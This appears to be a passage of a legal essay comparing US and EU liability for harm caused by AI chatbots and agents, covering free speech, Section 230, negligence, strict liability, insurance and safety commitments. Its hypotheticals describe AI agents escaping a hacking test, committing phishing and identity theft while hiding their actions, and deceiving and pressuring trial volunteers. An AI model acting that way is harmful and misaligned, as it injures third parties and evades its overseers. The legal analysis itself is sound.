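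Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She relied on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to delete posts that support a certain view, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to express. It is less clear that anyone has made such a choice if the company uses an AI model to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway thought Character.AI's output seemed more like the second example.

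The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis "cursory." Goldman says more bluntly that strings of words are plainly speech and that the only real question is who is speaking. They have the stronger argument here, because readers have an interest in receiving ideas whatever their source. If Congress made it illegal for chatbots to criticize the president, hardly anyone would accept that the First Amendment was irrelevant because no human had written the criticism.

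But a company can be liable for speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds, including OpenAI's warnings about errors and the lack of evidence that it was at fault. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, which a chatbot developer would not do.

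The plaintiffs in the California cases have a better argument in *McCollum* itself. The court distinguished Osbourne, who was not liable, from the radio station in *Weirum*, which was liable for a contest that sent teenagers racing around Los Angeles. It explained that the station had urged particular listeners to act during a live broadcast, while a record plays the same words to everyone. Like the station, a chatbot addresses particular people in real time, and it also adjusts its words to what each person has just written. If ChatGPT told Adam Raine to hide his intentions, as his parents allege, that is much closer to the radio contest than to a song.

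The shooting suits may depend on similar facts. OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Cases like the mushroom book one favor OpenAI if ChatGPT only repeated facts available in a library. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect that conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Help with planning a particular attack is harder to defend as the circulation of ideas.

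### Section 230 and whose words they are

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If I defame you on Facebook, you can sue me but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so Meta would lose this protection if it helped write my post.

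Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) read this as a sign that companies doubt the defense would work for chatbots. But OpenAI did raise it in *Raine*.

The argument against protection is that when ChatGPT answers a question, no other person has written that answer. An article in the Daily Journal points out that people value these systems because they produce new text rather than copies of existing pages. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover AI. Courts may give his opinion little weight, since they interpret the text Congress enacted, not what a co-author says about it decades later.

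A developer can argue that its model learned everything from other people's writing, so each reply is a remix of their content. The Daily Journal article cites law professor Eugene Volokh's response that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. By the developer's logic, a newspaper columnist would not be the author of a column. The remix argument also fails when a chatbot invents a false claim, because no one else supplied it.

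The developer can also argue that the user helped create the answer by asking for it. This is somewhat persuasive when a user pastes in a defamatory paragraph and asks for a translation, or tricks the system into producing something it would otherwise refuse. The law professor Jess Miers, quoted in Reason, thinks it is hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. But the statute covers anyone responsible even "in part", so the developer may still be responsible when the user contributed.

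Anna's chatbot might have produced three kinds of answer:

- It might have quoted a forum post that called the mushroom edible, and linked to it. Section 230 would probably protect the developer, because somebody else wrote the post.
- It might have summarized fifty posts as "foragers agree that this is safe". This is harder, especially if half of the posts had disagreed.
- It might have examined her photograph and replied that the mushroom was edible. Nobody else supplied that statement, so the defense should fail.

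Courts have so far mostly dealt with AI on social media, where some of the content comes from users. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes several such cases. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court was more doubtful about AI tools that improve or rewrite advertisements, and held that the extent of Meta's contribution was a question of fact. If courts will not dismiss a case in which AI only edited someone else's advertisement, a developer whose model wrote the whole reply is unlikely to get its case dismissed.

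Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court allowed the suit because the parents' claim treated Snap as a product designer rather than a publisher. Garcia's lawyers also sued over design, which helps a plaintiff against all of the defenses in this section.

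A developer that uses both speech defenses also has to explain how they fit together. Its Section 230 defense is that the words are someone else's, but its First Amendment defense is strongest if the words are its own. Goldman notes that Character Technologies avoided this conflict by relying on its users' right to read, so it didn't have to say who wrote the words. US courts let defendants plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge may eventually ask which position the company actually holds.

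Crowell & Moring warned in August 2026 that a feature that generates new content might lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. The warning followed *Meta v. Bonta*, in which a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds because the feeds only mirrored users' interests and were not the platforms' own expression. The platforms have appealed. The ruling may have limited relevance to chatbots, because a feed selects posts that people have already written, while a chatbot writes something new. That difference weakens the developer's claim to Section 230 protection but, if anything, strengthens its claim to be producing speech.

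### The EU's answer

European Union legislators have settled most of the argument over whether an AI system counts as a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) includes software in its definition of a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably exempt a hobbyist who posts a modified open-weight model.

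A developer can still try one version of the speech argument in Europe, because the directive's introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old rules in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, and the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

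The developer of Anna's chatbot might say that the chatbot, like the newspaper, gave her incorrect information. The best reply is that the chatbot's software produced the wrong answer, whereas the newspaper's ink and paper had nothing to do with its mistake. If every chatbot answer counted as information, the directive would hardly apply to chatbots, although its drafters expressly included AI systems. This argument seems likely to succeed, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

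Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release.

Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

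The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. A developer that says nobody can explain why its model gave an answer would be helping the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

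**Losses.** The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, which could include a psychosis that a chatbot made worse. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and loss of data, except data used even partly for work. Only people can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive over the July break-in. Jake Moffatt could not have used it over the airfare either, because his loss was purely financial.

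A developer can pay less if the victim was at fault, but not by blaming a third party. Its terms of use cannot exclude liability. In California, by contrast, a developer can often pay less for losses such as pain and suffering by blaming a third party.

**Risks that science could not detect.** Under the directive, a company has a defense if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew, and it applies for as long as the company controls the product. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in 2027, researchers discover in 2028 that it encourages delusions, and it harms a user in 2029. Because the company still runs the chatbot on its own servers, it cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the problem in 2027. Countries can also restrict this defense,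 and under the old rules Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it at all.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, and whether software counted as a product under that directive was disputed. An update that substantially changes an older chatbot can bring it under the new rules.

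EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* also gives that date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. If a country misses it, victims still cannot sue a private company directly under an EU directive. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that failed, a victim might have a claim against the government for missing the deadline.

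### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people and companies that sued under national fault rules, including for losses that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination by a hiring system. The claimant would still have had to prove fault. But if the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

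The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Officially, it did this because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the member states and the Parliament. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation to make European companies more competitive, and many governments and businesses thought the new product directive and the EU's AI Act were enough. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, blamed industry lobbying.

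Both explanations could be true, since lobbying is one reason legislators fail to agree. The withdrawal matters most to businesses and to people with purely financial losses, who still depend on each country's own rules. Those rules may require them to show how a developer's carelessness caused a particular output from a model that nobody fully understands.

### One injury under both systems

Suppose Anna used a commercial chatbot released in 2027 and lives in a country that has adopted the EU's rules. The table compares her claim with the one she would have in California.

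| | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a product? | Unsettled; she should focus on the app's design | Yes, though the developer may say the answer was only information |
| Carelessness | Not required for a strict product claim, but required if the chatbot is a service | Not required |
| Defect | Less safe than consumers expect; or the design caused the injury and the company cannot justify its risks | Less safe than people are entitled to expect; the court may have to presume this |
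| Causation | The defect was a substantial factor in her injury | She must prove the link, with the help of presumptions |
| Evidence | Broad pretrial access to the company's documents | Disclosure once her claim is plausible |
| Defenses based on speech | First Amendment and perhaps Section 230 | None in the directive itself |
| Damages | Medical costs, lost income and pain; punitive damages for malice, fraud or oppression | Medical costs and lost income; pain if national law allows it |

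In both places, Anna would need her photograph, the chatbot's reply and medical evidence that the mushroom damaged her liver. She could also show that other identification tools recognize the species, which suggests that a safer design was possible. In Europe, this might be enough to show that a defect is likely and shift the burden of proof to the company. In California, the company would first try to have the product claim dismissed, and she might spend a year or more arguing about whether the chatbot is a product.

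California could still be the better place to sue if Anna got past that stage. Her lawyers might be able to obtain the developer's internal test results and emails under the state's rules on pretrial evidence, and a jury could award far more for pain than many European courts would. A lawyer might also take the case in return for a share of the award. In Europe, she would have less to prove but might find it harder to pay for the suit.

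## Whether careful developers should pay, and harms too large to pay for

A developer can admit that its system did harm and still deny having been careless. In its answer to the Raines, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release and "took reasonable steps" to make its models safe. If a jury agrees, the negligence claim fails. The same evidence would make little difference under a strict liability rule, which many scholars think AI developers should face. But under either rule, no developer could pay the full damages for the largest harms.

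### How much care is reasonable?

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board, and proposed a formula. A precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

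B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose a developer is planning a hacking test for AI agents. There is a 2% chance that the agents will escape and do $50 million of damage to another company, which is an expected loss of $1 million. An extra barrier costing $200,000 would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss by $900,000, so leaving it out would be negligent. Round-the-clock monitoring would cost another $500,000 and cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would reduce the expected loss by only $50,000, so the developer could reasonably do without it.

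Juries rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is still useful for working out what the two sides disagree about, and with advanced AI they are likely to disagree about P, the probability of harm. Suppose a three-month delay for more testing would cost $50 million and remove a small risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the developer should wait. If it is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and the delay costs more than it saves. The answer changes at 1 in 20,000, and nobody can measure a risk that precisely when there are no past catastrophes to count.

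A jury would need to know the risk from one company's decision to release one model, and expert opinion doesn't help much with that. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents gave 25% or more, but those figures are about AI in general.

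To fill in the formula's B, somebody also has to name a precaution that the developer could have taken, and for some failures there may not have been one. If nobody knows how to train a model that never deceives people, the only sure precaution is to keep the model off the market. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* treats this as a basic weakness of negligence law, because courts do not usually count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares the developer to a driver who runs over a pedestrian in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers similarly narrow questions, such as whether they used well-established safety methods.

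Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about dangerously misaligned behavior by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A developer that admitted releasing a model it could not make safe would invite the jury to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

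Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model its developer knew was very dangerous. But the drug in *Lance* was allegedly too harmful for any patient, and few plaintiffs could show the same of a general-purpose model that millions of people use without trouble. Weil's objection still has force when a model is useful to most people and a small risk of serious harm remains after every known precaution.

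Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that a developer was careless, even when it was. Ramakrishnan's remedy is based on a rule that lets juries infer negligence from accidents that rarely happen without it. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby, who did not have to show how the warehouse had let it fall. Similarly, if a model steals a stranger's property or urges a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer that its developer had been careless. A judge might go further and make the developer prove that it was careful. A developer that proved this would still owe nothing.

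### How would courts decide now?

In 2024 Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey published RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide to current law for cases where a developer's model inflicts large-scale harm or helps someone else inflict it. The study concludes that existing law exposes developers to considerable liability, particularly if they do not use the industry's leading safety practices. How courts will rule when a third party misuses a model is less certain, because the states may differ.

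A developer has good reason to match its competitors' precautions, but doing so may not protect it from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. Judge Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Similarly, if every AI company ran hacking tests with the safeguards off and a weak barrier to the internet, a court could still find the practice unreasonable.

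The law may become clearer, because the American Law Institute is developing principles for AI cases from existing tort doctrine in its project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

### The case for making careful developers pay

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has long argued that negligence law makes people careful but does not make them do less of a risky activity. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but under negligence law the driver will not be liable for an accident if he was driving carefully. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for any accident on the detour and might take the shorter road.

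The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and runs 10 million tasks a year, each of which earns it $2 but causes an average of $3 of harm to strangers. Under negligence, the developer makes $20 million a year and owes nothing for the $30 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm and would lose $10 million a year, unless it dropped the riskiest tasks, charged more or found a new, safer method. The developer can work out which of these is cheapest better than a judge can.

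The most obvious route to strict liability is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which already covers dynamite and pet tigers. Under the American Law Institute's most recent version, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil would apply this rule to training and deploying AI systems whose properties are hard to predict or control, which courts could do without new legislation. A developer that says no amount of care could have prevented the harm would then be helping to prove that its activity is abnormally dangerous.

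Courts will probably resist holding AI developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities. They have generally applied that rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's highest court refused to apply it to a gun manufacturer because the danger came from the misuse of guns. A developer that sells access to its model could make the same argument. Training a frontier model is rare today because it costs so much, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers. The activity would then look more common, which would weaken the case for applying the rule.

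It is also difficult to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can carry out a long attack on a power grid by itself presumably qualifies, but Ramakrishnan asks whether one that only finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, does too. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, and a court that weighs that harm against the benefits is more or less back to asking about negligence.

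The July hacking test is a better candidate than the release of a chatbot. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it could not compare itself to a gun manufacturer, and very few organizations run such powerful models with their safeguards off. A court might doubt that copying private code counts as physical harm, but damage to a hospital's equipment would count.

Legislators could write a narrower rule, such as Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user could not have known, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped it. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and if neither the user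 nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Some torts depend on a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. For these, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer in a human who behaved that way, unless the developer could rebut the presumption.

This rule fits the cases that seem most unfair under current law because it covers theft and fraud but not every bad answer. A judge would still have to decide what would count as a tort if a person had done it, which is easier for phishing than for a poor medical guess. Legislatures may also be reluctant to adopt the rule. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that attempts to pass general liability laws for software developers have mostly faltered in the United States, unlike in the EU, which has a new product directive. A proposal in Illinois would even have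 shielded developers from some claims.

### What strict liability could cost

The strongest objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they do to others, even though they cannot charge for all the benefits they provide. If each of the 10 million tasks also brought $5 of benefit to people who paid nothing for it, stopping the tasks would make people worse off overall.

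Ramakrishnan's example is a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Its answers might prevent many accidental overdoses, but a few people might use them to harm themselves. The developer earns almost nothing from each overdose the chatbot prevents. If the developer had to pay for every injury, it would have good reason to make the chatbot refuse to discuss doses. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

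In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine traveling on a public road set fire to a farmer's haystack. An English judge reasoned that if the engine did not earn enough to pay for the damage, it "ought to be suppressed". But this assumes that a product's earnings are a fair measure of its value, which is not true of vaccines. In the 1980s, several American manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines, partly because of lawsuits. Congress responded by creating a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault.

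Weil answers that governments should subsidize useful AI directly and still make developers pay for harm. Shavell takes the same view of risky activities in general. A subsidy could keep a company in business, but it would not give the company a reason to let its chatbot answer medical questions, because the company would receive the subsidy either way and would still owe damages whenever an answer led to an injury. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could run such a program well. This objection seems right for advice and information, but it is much weaker against liability for an agent that robs a stranger, since a developer can prevent robberies without giving up much that is useful.

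Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has argued that liability rules that vary by state would put small developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies that strict liability has no compliance requirements, so a company would not need lawyers in fifty states to tell it which tests to run. That answers the concern about compliance, but damages are a bigger problem for a startup, which could go bankrupt over a single accident that a large company could pay for out of a week's revenue.

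Developers of open-weight models would have even more reason to worry, because they may earn nothing from people who download the model and so cannot raise prices to cover the risk. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model, which the university then carelessly retrains to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, it is hard to see why the original developer should pay when it had no reason to expect carelessness. Strict liability could also give a company that wants to avoid paying some reason to publish its model's weights, because attacks are harder to trace to an open model. Under negligence, a jury might hold the company liable for choosing the riskier option without a good reason, but under strict liability its reason would not matter.

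### Harms that no company could pay for

Suppose a firm can pay at most $10 billion, and releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion, but the firm expects to pay only a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million. The victims bear the other $990 million. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment is worth no more than the defendant can pay.

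The example is realistic in scale. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The largest AI developers might be able to raise more than $10 billion, but they would have to do it just after a catastrophe, when their shares might be worth very little.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this problem worse because a firm that faces bankruptcy whatever it does gains nothing by making the catastrophe smaller. Under negligence, the firm can hope that its precautions will persuade a jury that it isn't liable. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a firm that has $5 billion, faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The table shows what each program would cost the firm under strict liability.

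| Safety program | Cost of program | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Damages the firm expects to pay | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

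A purely self-interested firm would choose the basic program because it has the lowest total cost to the firm. Under the Hand formula, the firm should choose the comprehensive program, which costs $150 million more than the advanced program and prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

Negligence does better if juries would excuse a firm that had the advanced program. The firm would then pay $50 million for the program and no damages, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But a jury that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million, while a firm with no safety program at all expects to lose only $100 million. So the firm would go back to the basic program and risk paying damages. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programs. On these numbers,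 that incentive could be enough for the advanced program, but not for the comprehensive one, whatever juries decided.

Real managers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their consciences and their own safety. But Friedman points out that a firm that slows down for safety may lose its customers and investors to one that doesn't.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part, and some of them get sick. They can sue for their injuries, and the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer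 took, because a system that does this might have done something far worse in another setting.

In the example of the $10 billion firm, the court has to make up for $990 million of expected harm that the firm would never pay for. Suppose the model also has a separate 1 in 5 chance of causing a near miss. If the firm had to pay an extra $4.95 billion for a near miss, it would expect to pay a fifth of that, or $990 million. The firm would then have the same reason to be careful as if it could pay for the catastrophe in full.

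Weil's formula divides this sum among the people who sue. Each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect damages, here $990 million. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total harm that the developer should have expected and that people can sue over. If the near miss would do $100 million of damage to one plaintiff, C<sub>P</sub> is $100 million and C<sub>T</sub> is $20 million. The plaintiff receives $990 million × ($100 million ÷ $20 million), or $4.95 billion.

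The last part of the formula adjusts for how closely the near miss is related to the catastrophe. E<sub>P</sub> is high if the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have made the catastrophe less likely, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of the same measure across all the harms that people could sue over. Deceiving patients should therefore cost a developer more than an ordinary software crash that did the same damage. Without this adjustment, a company could save money by preventing embarrassing small accidents while doing nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

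Weil suggests estimating C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done. That is reasonable for a system that causes many small injuries, but it makes the award too small after a rare near miss. In the example, C<sub>T</sub> would be $100 million instead of $20 million, and the award would fall to $990 million. Since the firm would have only a 1 in 5 chance of paying that award, it would expect to pay $198 million for a risk of $990 million.

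The proposal works worst when near misses are unlikely. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 50, the court would have to award $49.5 billion, nearly five times what the firm has, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil concedes that the proposal would not work very well if developers expect few warnings before a catastrophe.

Somebody also has to estimate N. Weil would test whether a model can cause particular catastrophes and how likely it is to try, with experts for each side arguing over the results. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he says that juries' estimates need not be accurate as long as they are not consistently too high or too low. That may be optimistic, because an estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the award from $4.95 billion to about $50 billion or $500 million. In a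 reply published by LawAI, Weil fairly points out that regulators would have to make the same estimates, at least implicitly. But unlike a jury, a regulator can revise its estimate every year.

Existing law would not allow such an award, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that courts are unlikely to drop that requirement for AI alone, so legislatures would probably have to do it. The constitutional limit on punitive damages would be harder for a statute to overcome. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's actual damages would be valid, and the award in the example is almost fifty times the damages. Legislators might do better to call the payment a fee for creating risk and collect it through a regulator.

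### What Anthropic told investors, and what insurers exclude

Anthropic has described some of these problems itself, in the share prospectus it published on October 26, 2026. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page prospectus, including the danger that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

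The prospectus also covers who would pay. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warned it could face large and unpredictable claims if agents cause harm while acting for users, and was unsure how far its contracts would protect it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that the company regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also said that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

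Companies list every risk they can think of in these statements, partly because investors can sue over one that was left out, so the statements are not forecasts. But the warning about insurance is informative because it fits what insurers have been doing. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses in general liability policies to exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, wrote the clauses, and each insurer decides whether to use them. In 2025, W.R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, which applies to almost any use of AI. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, generally with limits far below what a catastrophe would cost.

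Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI. Thousands of companies may rely on the same model, so a single flaw could affect them all on the same day, whereas a warehouse fire usually affects only one customer.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model would not be allowed to train or release it. This would give a veto to insurers, who have money at stake and are less enthusiastic about the technology than the developer's managers. The insurance would also ensure that there was money for the victims of moderately large accidents.

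Compulsory insurance would do much less about a trillion-dollar loss. Weil told Filan in 2024 that insurance policies usually covered at most around $10 billion. In the example with a 1 in 1,000 risk, an insurer with a $10 billion policy expects to pay out $10 million, so it would base its premium on that figure rather than on the $1 billion of expected harm. Even if the insurer and the firm each paid $10 billion, victims would get 2% of what they had lost. Compulsory insurance could also push out small developers if insurers did not know how to assess them and refused to cover them.

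Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Private companies would not build reactors without protection from enormous claims, and insurers would not cover the full risk, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With roughly 95 reactors, this makes about $16 billion available. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims. The largest test so far was the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, for which insurers paid about $71 million.

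Friedman's plan for AI resembles the shared part of this scheme, but it is modeled on the funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by such things as the computing power it used and its revenue from AI. Developers would therefore have a reason to watch one another and share safety methods. A developer might take more risks if it knew its rivals would pay, so Friedman would normally make the developer that caused the catastrophe spend everything it had before the others contributed.

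Ten developers that could each pay $10 billion into a shared fund could cover $100 billion of harm. For the 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion loss, they would together expect to pay $100 million, ten times as much as one firm would but only a tenth of the expected harm. They would also have less control over one another than reactor owners do. A reactor needs a federal license and stays in one place, whereas a developer can publish its model's weights from a country whose companies don't pay into the fund.

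Congress could copy the Price-Anderson pool without its cap on liability. The cap was meant to persuade companies to build reactors, and AI developers have not needed such persuasion to build AI.

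## Public safety commitments used as evidence against the companies that made them

Congress has not set up a shared fund for AI disasters, and the federal government has relied heavily on developers' own promises to prevent them. Victims can use those promises as evidence in court. A victim who cannot name a safety law that the developer broke may still be able to show that the developer did not do what it said it was doing.

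### What developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test their most powerful models before release, protect the models' weights from theft, and publish what the models could and could not do. The dangers to test for included help with hacking and models that copy themselves. The White House called these "voluntary commitments", and the companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

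Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised that, as a last resort, it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set itself. The signatories again called these "voluntary commitments".

Most frameworks make conditional commitments. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Companies have usually left themselves room to depart from these commitments. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind introduced its framework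 in 2024 as "exploratory".

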